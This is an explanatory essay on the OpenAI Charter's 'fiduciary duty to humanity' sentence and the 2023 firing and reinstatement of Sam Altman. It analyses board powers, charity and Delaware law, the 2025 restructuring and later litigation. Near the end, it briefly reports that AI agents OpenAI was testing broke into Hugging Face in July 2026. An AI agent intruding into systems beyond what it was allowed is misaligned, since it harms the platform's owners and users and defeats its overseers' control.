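# "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity": the OpenAI Charter and the firing of Sam Altman

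## The Charter sentence and the firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Elon Musk and several others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. In April 2018 it published the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles that includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, who was then chief executive. Five days later he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Journalists and commentators cited the Charter sentence to explain how a board could dismiss the head of such a valuable company without consulting its investors.

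People who argue about the firing often conflate three questions: whether the board had the power to fire Altman, whom the directors had to serve in using that power, and whether they used it well. The Charter sentence is mostly relevant to the second. The word "charter" also causes some confusion, because lawyers use it for a certificate of incorporation, the document that founders file with a state to create a corporation and set its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit has such a certificate in Delaware. The 2018 Charter is a separate document that OpenAI wrote for the public and published on its website.

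### What the Charter contains

The Charter is about a page long. It opens with OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and says OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve it. The four sections that follow are headed "Broadly distributed benefits", "Long-term safety", "Technical leadership" and "Cooperative orientation". OpenAI's page is undated, but Timelines Wiki dates the release to 9 April 2018, which is consistent with The Next Web's news report on the new document, *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), published the following day.

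The sentence about fiduciary duty appears under the first heading, "Broadly distributed benefits". In the paragraph before it, OpenAI commits to use whatever influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Immediately after the sentence, OpenAI says it expects to need "substantial resources", and promises to "always diligently act to minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders" where these could compromise broad benefit. In this context, OpenAI was telling readers that it would have to raise a great deal of money, but would put humanity ahead of its staff and the people with a stake in it.

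"Our" means OpenAI as an organization. The Charter doesn't mention a board of directors, a chief executive or a dismissal, and it contains no procedure for holding OpenAI to the duty. It is more specific under "Long-term safety", where OpenAI undertook to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The Charter suggests a trigger for that commitment, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but gives no trigger or example for the fiduciary duty.

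The meaning of "OpenAI" also changed within a year. In April 2018 the organization was a nonprofit. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a new for-profit company, OpenAI LP, and said that "OpenAI" would now refer to that company, while the original body would be called "OpenAI Nonprofit". In the same post, OpenAI described OpenAI LP's "primary fiduciary obligation" as "to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter". The duty now belonged to a particular legal entity and was to advance the Charter's aims, whereas the duty in the Charter was to humanity itself.

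The Charter names no author, but Brockman used wording close to the sentence in an email to Musk and others in January 2018, about three months before the Charter was published. He urged them to try to remain a nonprofit and wrote that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity", according to Luciano-Adams in *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*, a report on the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. This secondhand evidence does not establish who drafted the Charter, but it suggests that the idea was circulating while the founders were arguing over whether to take investors' money. Luciano-Adams also reported that in 2023 Brockman proposed a revised charter with warmer language about capitalism, which the board never approved.

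### What a fiduciary duty is

A fiduciary is someone whom the law requires to act for another's benefit, such as a trustee who manages a child's inheritance or a company director. Lawyers usually divide a director's fiduciary duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and decide with reasonable attention, so a director who approves a merger without looking at the terms may breach it. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests ahead of those they serve. A director who steers a contract to a firm he secretly owns breaches the duty of loyalty, even if he reviewed the contract carefully.

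In an ordinary company, the directors owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders, who can protect their interests by electing directors, voting them out, or suing. A charity has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the organization and to the charitable purpose in its founding documents, and the state's attorney general can go to court over that purpose on the public's behalf.

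For OpenAI that means the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the company's later restructuring, wrote to both of them in 2025. Its first letter, *An Open Letter*, describes "a legally enforceable duty to favor the interests of the public over investors". In a follow-up, the coalition reminded them that they had authority over the nonprofit board's decisions. The coalition was arguing against the restructuring, but on this point its account is the standard one for charities.

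A duty owed "to humanity" does not quite match either arrangement. Humanity holds no shares, elects no directors and cannot give instructions as a client would, and its members disagree about what would benefit them. The nearest thing in law is a charitable purpose that names humanity as the beneficiary, in which case the directors are accountable for their loyalty to that purpose. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm that drew lessons from the episode for other boards, thought that OpenAI's structure and its "strong public mission statements" may have complicated the directors' duty of loyalty when they decided to fire Altman. The firm compared the Charter sentence, which is not about directors, with another OpenAI statement that each director has fiduciary duties to perform because the board is still the board of a nonprofit.

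Outside enforcement is slow and rare, so much depends on the directors themselves. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post from a Columbia Law School blog, argues that OpenAI's structure let in private investment while trying to protect the charity's purposes, and that this protection depended on how board members carried out their duties.

### The structure in November 2023

By November 2023 OpenAI was a group of companies headed by a charity, OpenAI, Inc. The charity had six directors and controlled a for-profit subsidiary, which did the research and sold the products. OpenAI had created the subsidiary in 2019 because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and had called it a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling, which was 100 times their investment for the first round of investors, and everything above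 the ceiling went to the nonprofit. Their contracts put the Charter ahead of their returns. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) reported that Microsoft had invested about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. The venture capital firms that had invested had no say in the company's decisions either. Fortune (2023) reported that none of the directors could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI itself had described a looser rule in 2019, under which a minority of directors could hold stakes but could not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

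### The vote and the statement of 17 November

Three of the six directors ran the company: Altman; Brockman, the board's chairman and OpenAI's president; and Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI had listed eight directors in March 2019, but BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* reports that a number of senior members left in the following years, often citing conflicts of interest. With six directors instead of eight, Sutskever and the three outsiders had enough votes for a majority.

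Those four voted to remove Altman on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and announced the decision the next day. Confino, citing the news site Axios, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard about it one minute before the public did. Brockman chaired the board but wrote that he had not known the meeting would happen. His colleagues removed him as chairman and asked him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, Robison (2023) reported that day in *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO*. Microsoft's shares fell 1.7 percent, cutting its market value by nearly $47 billion.

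The announcement on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2023) gives one reason for the decision. After "a deliberative review process", the directors had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities. They no longer had confidence in him. They gave no example of what he had concealed or misstated. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would become interim chief executive.

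The mission comes up in two places. In a quoted statement, the directors wrote that OpenAI "was deliberately structured to advance our mission", restated that mission, and added that the board "remains fully committed to serving this mission". The last paragraph recounts that OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit in 2015 and was restructured in 2019 to bring in capital while preserving the nonprofit's mission, governance and oversight. It also notes that most of the board was independent and that the independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. The only reference to the Charter is in the final sentence, where the directors wrote that, despite the company's rapid growth, it remained the board's "fundamental governance responsibility" to "advance OpenAI’s mission and preserve the principles of its Charter".

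The board invoked the Charter as a whole in its announcement, but did not quote the sentence about humanity or use the word "fiduciary". Nor did the directors write that Altman had broken any principle of the Charter or put anyone in danger. They wrote, several paragraphs apart, that the board was responsible for the mission and that Altman's lack of candor had kept it from meeting its responsibilities. Many readers combined these two statements into an argument, but the directors did not. Because the directors gave no example of the conduct they had in mind, outsiders could not judge how serious the obstruction had been.

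### The five days

Over the weekend OpenAI's executives and investors pressed for Altman's return. Murati, who had earlier told board members of her doubts about his leadership, now tried to rehire him and Brockman in different roles. At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, she and other executives said the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within half an hour. The directors did neither. Late on Sunday 19 November they replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff in a memo that they stood by their decision.

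Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. On Monday 20 November he told Bloomberg that anyone else who wanted to leave OpenAI would be welcome too. He also wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed, remarking that "surprises are bad." OpenAI's structure gave him no vote against the directors, but Microsoft supplied the computing power for OpenAI's products and could now offer jobs to its whole staff. Karen Brenner of New York University's Stern School of Business told Confino that the investors had little formal say in governance but a lot of say in practice because the capital was theirs.

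By that evening, more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal four days earlier, also signed. Without him, the remaining three directors made up half of the original six-member board.

Late on Tuesday 21 November in San Francisco, already Wednesday the 22nd on the East Coast, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair it, and the other members would be Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, who kept his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Brockman also returned to the company. Altman did not rejoin the board until the following March.

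The nonprofit kept its formal control through the crisis. In October 2025 it became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business under it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints the business's directors and can replace them at any time, and both Altman and D'Angelo sit on the Foundation's board. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw little chance that this board would dismiss Altman again, since its newer members were pressing the company harder for investor returns. In April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* under Altman's name (Altman, 2026). Euronews (2026) compared it with the Charter and found the mission in both. The five new principles, which have headings such as "Democratization" and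 "Universal prosperity", do not include the sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity.

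## How commentators read the sentence

In the days after the firing, commentators explained the board's behavior by saying that the directors worked for humanity and not for the investors. They either quoted the Charter sentence or inferred this from OpenAI's mission or the company's description of its own structure. Some thought this answered the investors' complaints. Others accepted that it was true on paper, but thought that the people who supplied OpenAI's money and labor could undo anything the board decided.

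### A board that answered to humanity

Confino quoted the sentence in the first paragraph of his 20 November Fortune article, three days after the firing. He wrote that the board answered to "none other than all of mankind" instead of shareholders. He used this to explain a decision that would look reckless at an ordinary company, where a board with a duty to shareholders would not normally risk losing hundreds of employees.

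An investor's loss matters to a charity's directors only if it affects the charity's purpose, for instance by leaving the charity unable to pay for its research. *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) reports that when the board fired Altman, venture capital firms were negotiating to buy stakes in OpenAI at a valuation of $86 billion. The sale could have made many employees rich. If the directors' duty was to humanity, that was no reason either to keep Altman or to dismiss him. The directors needed evidence about his conduct to justify dismissing him, and they had published none.

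The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* similarly says that the organization's charter "tasks directors with representing the interests of" humanity. The magazine puts only the word "humanity" in quotation marks, and the reference to directors is its own. It was also much less respectful of the arrangement. Under the nonprofit's bylaws the directors chose one another, so the board had always been "answerable only to itself". Confino likewise wrote that the board "answers to no one", a few paragraphs after saying that it answered to mankind. Both descriptions can be true only if "answering to humanity" just means that the directors should consider humanity's interests. The Economist thought the firing had backfired, since it increased the pressure from investors and employees that the structure was supposed to resist, and remarked that "that tiny part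 of humanity, at least, clearly feels misrepresented".

Ann Skeet, who directs work on leadership ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, gave a fuller defense of the board. Her article, *OpenAI’s Board Might Have Been Dysfunctional–but They Made the Right Choice*, appeared on 27 November, after Altman had returned. It quoted the mission but not the Charter sentence. Skeet argued that a nonprofit's board holds the institution in trust for the community it serves, in this case all of humanity, so directors who believed that the chief executive was failing the mission had cause to act. If the mission called for caution, she argued, then caution was "a worthy goal to pursue", even if investors found it unattractive.

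Skeet admitted that outsiders still didn't know how Altman had been less than straightforward with the board. She suggested some possible reasons for the firing. Altman was working to start two other companies, and in an interview days earlier he had called artificial general intelligence a "ridiculous and meaningless term", although OpenAI's mission is built on it. These guesses better support her claim that the board was entitled to judge Altman by the mission than the claim in her title that it judged correctly. She also criticized the directors' conduct and acknowledged that OpenAI could do little for humanity without staff or money.

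Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubted that the sentence could guide a board at all. The paper quoted it and compared it with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a famous New York case in which one of two partners in a property lease took a valuable new lease for himself without telling the other. The court held that he should have disclosed the opportunity and let his partner share in it. That duty was strict, and both men could have known what it required. Latsonas found it hard to see how a duty to humanity, "in its breadth", could bind anyone in the same way. This objection weakens any defense of the firing that rests on the sentence alone, because directors would know from so broad a duty that investors don't come first, but would get very little help in deciding whether to dismiss a particular chief executive.

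### "But they have the money"

Matt Levine, a former banker who writes about finance for Bloomberg, began his column of 20 November with the board's formal power. In a passage that Willison (2023) posted on his blog, Levine imagined the structure working as designed. The investors "wailed and gnashed their teeth", but they had agreed to the terms and had no legal recourse. The board and its new chief executive "cut them a check for their capped return and said 'bye'", then went back to running OpenAI for humanity's benefit. In his scenario, a benign superintelligence solved everyone's problems, no one needed Microsoft's products, and capitalism ended.

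The joke depends on OpenAI having a superintelligence and enough money to pay off its investors, so that it no longer needs them. In November 2023 it had neither. Levine described the actual position in lines that *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash* (Aspan, 2023) quoted the next day. The board had all the governance rights and the investors had none, he wrote, but "they have the money." The directors could keep controlling the legal entities forever, but if everyone left to join Altman at Microsoft, he asked, "what is the point of continuing to control OpenAI?" Neither passage includes the Charter sentence. Levine was arguing from governance rights and contracts, and his conclusion would hold whatever duty the directors owed.

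### How a board with full legal rights can lose

A board can legally choose executives and direct the company's business, but it can't force anyone to work there, and its legal rights are a slow remedy if a supplier stops supplying the company.

Kahn described how OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. It had lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. Training GPT-4, its latest model, had cost more than $100 million by Altman's account, while OpenAI had received a total of $130.5 million in donations in its years as a pure nonprofit. Microsoft had so far delivered only a fraction of the money it had promised, and could delay the next installment. OpenAI also trained and ran its models entirely in Microsoft's data centers, and could not easily move to another provider because specialized chips were scarce worldwide. If Microsoft had cut off the computing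 power, OpenAI might have been able to sue, but Kahn thought Microsoft could do serious damage before OpenAI's lawyers "could even get to the courthouse door".

Kahn called OpenAI's structure "a time bomb" and traced this weakness to 2019, when Altman made the first deal with Microsoft, for $1 billion. OpenAI relied on that one company for most of its cash and computing, which in effect gave Microsoft control, although no governance document did.

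Kahn and Confino both wrote that Microsoft could withhold computing power. Neither reported that Nadella had threatened to do so, and Confino wrote that Nadella planned to stay in business with OpenAI. Nadella did openly offer jobs, and Microsoft's existing rights to OpenAI's technology made that offer more dangerous to the board. According to Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, Microsoft had a perpetual license to all of OpenAI's intellectual property short of AGI, including the source code and the model weights (the numerical values a model acquires in training). Microsoft lacked only the people who could develop them further. If those people moved to Microsoft, it could continue OpenAI's work outside the board's control. Stratechery suggested one could argue that Microsoft had "just acquired OpenAI for $0".

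The job offer also made it easier for employees to act together. An engineer who resigns alone in protest gives up a valuable stake and probably changes nothing. With an offer open to everyone, hundreds of people could threaten to leave at once, with much less risk to each. Staying had meanwhile become less attractive. OpenAI's employees hoped to sell their profit rights to outside investors in the $86 billion deal. Kahn explained that if the investors withdrew, employees' own prospects would suffer, and they might leave, or threaten to, unless Altman returned. Employees therefore had a financial motive, but it is unclear from the mass letter how many acted on it. They could also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or anger at directors who would not explain themselves.

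### Whether profit had won

Several critics drew a broad conclusion from the board's defeat. In *OpenAI has executed its turbulent priests*, published in the New Statesman, Dunn (2023) wrote that the structure had given the directors "a power they would never really be able to exercise". OpenAI had told prospective investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", but Dunn objected that Nadella had not given $13 billion in that spirit and that "the money was always going to win". Dunn also attributed to OpenAI's charter the statement that its "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". Those words come from OpenAI's web page about its structure, where they describe the nonprofit, and do not appear in the 2018 Charter.

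The technology writer Ed Zitron was harsher in a Scientific American opinion piece, *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. He quoted only the mission's promise to benefit humanity, and concluded that the nonprofit was now "entirely beholden to the forces of capitalism". Kevin Roose of the New York Times quoted neither the Charter nor the mission in *A.I. Belongs to the Capitalists Now*, a column that Portside republished. He saw a contest between people who thought of AI as a profitable tool and people who feared it, and wrote that "Team Capitalism won." He expected that any cautious voices on the new board would lack the old board's ability to shut the company down in an instant. The nonprofit kept formal control, though, so his prediction was about who would sit on the board and what they would be willing to do.

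Some charities control large businesses successfully, so "money always wins" is too strong a lesson to draw from this case. Aspan cited the journalist Felix Salmon's examples of Patagonia, the clothing company, and Novo Nordisk, the drug maker, where a nonprofit uses a corporate subsidiary's profits to fund its work. OpenAI's business, by contrast, was losing money and needed continued funding from an outside company, so its nonprofit was in a much weaker position.

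OpenAI's directors could not keep Altman out of the company, but their legal rights also gave them some bargaining power. Investors had to press for a negotiated settlement, which left D'Angelo on the board and, for a time, Altman off it.

### "The board can fire me"

Altman had presented the board's power over him as a safeguard. In a 2017 interview that Latsonas quotes, he described OpenAI as a nonprofit that wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". At the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco on 22 June 2023 (Robison 2023), the Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang asked him why people should trust him. "You shouldn't," he replied. According to *Sam Altman*, Fast Company Middle East's collection of his remarks from the event, he added that he had no shares with extra votes, and then: "The board can fire me. I think that's important." Analytics India Magazine also quotes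 him as saying that the board would over time need "to be democratised to include all of humanity". This came close to conceding The Economist's later criticism, because it implied that humanity did not yet have a say in choosing the directors.

After Altman was fired in November, his critics turned the remark against him. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, took the title of *No one person should be trusted here* from the same answer. He cited a notice to investors that the company existed to advance the nonprofit's mission, and wrote on 19 November that the tail appeared instead "to have wagged the dog". He added that the mission was in danger only if there was some substance to the board's concerns, a condition that other critics often left out.

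Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, was blunter in WIRED's *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." The board did fire Altman, but he was out of the job for only five days. Ord's point is about whether the dismissal could last. If it could not, Altman's assurance was worth little. Ord also thought that if the board had been powerless all along, it was probably good to expose this. People who had counted on the board to restrain OpenAI would know to look elsewhere. Nicolas Moës of the Future Society, a think tank, looked to governments, telling WIRED that they "are the only ones who can say no to investors."

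Altman took the remark more lightly. When a Bloomberg interviewer at Davos in January 2024 brought up his earlier comments about the board's power to fire him, he answered, "The board did that," Fortune (2024) reported. He said that in the immediate aftermath he had not expected to return. In a letter to California's attorney general, the consumer advocacy organization Public Citizen argued that the board seemed to have been replaced for trying to carry out its core duties, which suggested that the nonprofit was "the subordinate partner" in a corporate group it was supposed to control.

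## What OpenAI's governing documents allowed the board to do

The board's power to fire Altman came from Delaware corporate law, the nonprofit's bylaws and the nonprofit's control of the companies beneath it. The directors would have had that power even if OpenAI had never published a Charter. The Charter still had some legal effect in November 2023, because OpenAI had written it into contracts with people who held stakes in the business. Those contracts limited what stakeholders could demand from the company but gave the board no extra power over its chief executive.

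### The power to dismiss

Delaware law gives a corporation's board authority over its affairs, whether the corporation is a business or a charity. The board can appoint the chief executive and can remove him without first proving misconduct. An executive with an employment contract may have a claim for severance pay, but a court will not normally order a company to keep him in charge.

OpenAI's bylaws also let a majority of the directors add or remove directors. Altman was both CEO and a director, and firing him as CEO would not by itself have removed him from the board. Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner held four of the six votes, so they could fire Altman, remove him from the board, and remove Brockman as chairman.

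The four directors' procedure is easier to question than their authority to act. Delaware law lets directors act without a meeting only if all of them consent in writing, and a special meeting normally requires notice to every director. Brockman wrote that he had not known about the meeting. If he received no notice, he or Altman might have been able to challenge the vote in court. Neither sued, and winning would have gained them little because the same four directors could have given proper notice and voted again.

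The board of an ordinary company can also dismiss its chief executive without asking investors, but shareholders who think the directors made a mistake can elect new ones. At a start-up, the main investors often hold enough votes or board seats to do this quickly. OpenAI's investors could not vote on who sat on the board, and only the existing directors could replace its members.

### The charitable purpose and the chain of control

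The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation limits what its directors may use their power for. Not For Private Gain quotes its purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", as opposed to "the private gain of any person". This is the nearest legal counterpart to the Charter sentence. If a corporation acts outside its stated purpose, a court may be able to block the act as *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"). Not For Private Gain used that argument against the proposal to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. The argument would have been weak against the firing, because a charity can change its chief executive and still pursue the same purpose.

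*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026) opens by quoting the Charter sentence alongside similar pledges from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The three pledges have different legal weight. Google DeepMind's comes from its "About" page and OpenAI's from the Charter, while Anthropic's is in its certificate of incorporation, which it can change only by filing an amendment with the state. OpenAI can revise the Charter without filing anything, but it would have to file an amendment to change the purpose stated in the nonprofit's certificate.

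The nonprofit's charitable purpose could affect the business that developed and sold the technology because the nonprofit controlled that business. OpenAI describes its for-profit arm as always having been "governed and controlled by the nonprofit". In 2023 the nonprofit did this through OpenAI GP LLC, a company it controlled that managed the companies below it. The manager of a limited liability company can run the business without the investors' approval, except where the operating agreement requires it. Altman was chief executive of OpenAI GP and signed contracts on its behalf. His authority over the business therefore came from the nonprofit, whose directors could revoke it.

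### A contract that put the Charter ahead of profit

The Charter appears in the operating agreements of companies lower in OpenAI's corporate structure, such as Aestas, LLC (2023), through which OpenAI's staff appear to have held their stakes. A notice on the cover of the Aestas agreement puts the company's duty to the mission and "the principles advanced in the OpenAI Inc. Charter" ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". According to the notice, the company may never make a profit and is free to put all its cash flow into research "without any obligation to the Members". The investor notice that Marcus cited in November 2023 had the same premise.

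The duty to humanity is one of the Charter's principles, so people who accepted these terms had agreed that it came before their returns. Such a clause has real force because Delaware law lets the parties to an operating agreement reduce or remove the fiduciary duties that a manager would otherwise owe them, as long as they keep a basic obligation of good faith. The contract therefore allowed Aestas to give up profit for the sake of the mission, even if an employee complained.

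The clause could help the board defend a decision, but it did not give the board the power to make one. Without the clause, the four directors could still have removed Altman, though investors would have had a better argument that OpenAI GP, as manager, owed them some protection. If the bylaws had instead required five of six votes to dismiss a chief executive, the four directors could not have removed him, regardless of the Charter's stated duty to humanity.

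The clause also made it important who could rewrite the Charter. If the board had approved Brockman's 2023 draft, with its warmer language about capitalism, it might have changed what ranked above profit in these contracts, depending on whether the contracts referred to the Charter as it stood at signing or to any later version.

Employees who left had even fewer rights. Under the Aestas agreement, they kept a share of future profits on vested units but could not vote or inspect the company's books. They also had 60 days to sign a general release of claims against the company, with a few exceptions, or lose every unit. Employees who resigned in protest and wanted to sue would have had to give up either their units or most of their claims. Threatening to resign together gave employees much more leverage, because the threat worked before anyone had left.

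### One dismissal under three rules

Suppose a board no longer trusts its chief executive while investors are negotiating to buy shares at a valuation of $86 billion, as they were at OpenAI. The directors expect dismissing him to end the sale and cut the company's value by a tenth, or $8.6 billion. Directors of an ordinary company, a public benefit corporation (PBC) or a charity could all still dismiss him, but they would have to justify it differently in each case.

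Directors of an ordinary company are supposed to avoid harm like the $8.6 billion loss. They could still dismiss Altman if they thought shareholders would lose more in the long run by keeping an executive whose word the board couldn't rely on. Delaware courts generally defer to directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith, so a lawsuit would probably fail, although shareholders could vote in a new board. The directors could not defend the loss just by arguing that humanity would be better off.

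The directors of a PBC have more discretion, because the board decides how to weigh shareholders' interests against society's, as Claims Journal (2026) notes. This rule would protect the directors if they fired the chief executive because they thought the public benefit justified an $8.6 billion loss, and also if they kept the chief executive because they thought the loss was too large. It would therefore be hard to show that they had broken the rule.

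A charity's directors would count investors' and employees' losses only as far as they affected the mission. If the share sale's failure would drive away researchers the charity depends on, or leave it unable to pay for computing power, the directors have to take that into account, and they may breach their duty of care if they never look into it. They could even keep the chief executive to save the sale, as long as they did so to fund the charity's work.

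The charity rule applied to OpenAI's directors in November 2023. Employees could not claim that the company had promised them a sale, because the Aestas agreement let the manager, OpenAI GP, decide how many units they could sell, when, at what price and to whom.

### Who can enforce a duty to humanity

Members of the public generally can't sue a charity's directors for neglecting its purpose, so enforcement falls to the attorneys general. California's law applies to charities from other states that do business or hold assets there, which includes OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation headquartered in San Francisco.

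An attorney general works much more slowly than the board's opponents did in November 2023. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes an investigation that had lasted about a year and a half, whereas Altman returned within five days. It's also unclear whom an attorney general could have sued that week. The directors had used a power they clearly held. Microsoft and the venture capital firms wanted the decision reversed, but they were not the charity's fiduciaries.

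Investors had weak grounds for a lawsuit. The nonprofit's directors owed their duties to the charity, and the investors' contracts with the business put the mission ahead of their returns. Those contracts would not have barred a claim of fraud or bad faith, but investors would have had to show that the directors had deceived them or acted for an improper reason, not just that the decision had shocked them or lost them money.

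Musk, who had given money to the nonprofit, did sue. *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, published in The Flaw, recounts his allegation that OpenAI had breached its fiduciary duties by abandoning its nonprofit commitments. A group of former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, filed an amicus brief (a submission from people who are not parties to the case) urging the court to take the constraints of the original nonprofit form seriously. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, was mainly about OpenAI's turn toward profit, although witnesses also testified about the firing. On 18 May 2026 the court dismissed Musk's claims because he had waited too long to bring them. It did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a duty to its charitable purpose, or what such a duty would have required.

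### The 2025 memorandum

The Charter gained another legal role in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists the commitments OpenAI made in return for the attorney general's agreement not to object to the change.

Paragraph 4 requires the PBC to publish the Charter, and describes it as setting out the principles the PBC "will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain (2026) reads this as a requirement to adopt those principles. That may be what the attorney general intended, but the paragraph expressly requires only that the PBC publish the Charter. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the PBC's mission, but it has no similar requirement for a change to the Charter.

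Paragraph 5 comes closest to the Charter sentence. Under it, the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, the mission and the nonprofit's "public beneficiaries", in accordance with Delaware law. Unlike the Charter, it identifies who owes the duty. It also ties the directors' loyalty to a purpose in a filed document, which a court can interpret more easily than the interests of humanity.

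Paragraph 8 requires the directors of the business to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. That part of their work now falls under a standard close to the charity's. On other matters, they follow the usual PBC rule.

It isn't clear which standard would govern a dismissal like Altman's. If the directors believed a chief executive was hiding safety problems from them, they could make a good case that removing him was a safety decision, and they would not have to weigh the $8.6 billion in the example. If he had misled them about his outside investments, they probably would have to weigh it. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

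The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held only 26 percent of the business when the restructuring closed, so its control depends on a special class of shares. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* describes the nonprofit's right to appoint the business's directors as exclusive, but its right to remove them as "non-exclusive". The nonprofit therefore no longer has the sole power to remove directors that it had in 2023, although it still chooses their replacements.

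The two boards also have mostly the same members. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both, and the exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Christiano's appointment in September 2026 met a requirement for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company. If the Foundation's directors wanted to replace the board of the business, most of them would be replacing themselves. The memorandum addresses this conflict with annual training for directors who serve on both boards, covering their duties in each role.

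Lévesque is skeptical of all such arrangements. She argues that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal structure, end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, gave a little evidence to the contrary in *Musk v. Altman*. He testified that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which reported the testimony, found it encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why this happened. It's hard to tell whether the delays tested Lévesque's claim without knowing what they cost OpenAI.

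OpenAI has been less clear about the Charter's status. "Our principles", which Altman published in April 2026, omits the sentence about humanity and does not mention the Charter. Altman promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but did not explain whether the new list replaced the Charter's principles. The Charter stayed online, and the sentence was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. The memorandum also requires the PBC to report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not published the first of these reports, which could show whether the company still treats the sentence as a commitment.

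Only the attorney general and the nonprofit are parties to the memorandum. They must take any dispute over it to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and can end the agreement if both consent in writing. The attorney general sued OpenAI in that court in November 2026, but on other grounds. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain thought the incident raised doubts about whether OpenAI was following the mission-only rule for safety decisions. The California attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and the PBC as defendants, but the statutes cited in its caption concern unfair competition and public nuisance. Under those laws, the state can argue that OpenAI misled and endangered the public, and does not have to ask a judge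 to decide what would benefit humanity.

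## Whether the firing served a duty to humanity

The four directors may have fired Altman for the sake of OpenAI's mission even if firing him was unlikely to advance it. In November 2023 they published almost no evidence about their motives or the firing's likely effect on the mission. Much more has come out since, mainly from a law firm's review of the firing and from testimony in Musk's lawsuit.

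### The directors' reasons

The directors have said that no single incident led to the firing. Toner testified that they had talked about "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Her best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which the board learned about from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the firing, have replied that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That is a fair answer to the claim that the launch was reckless, but it doesn't explain why nobody told the directors.

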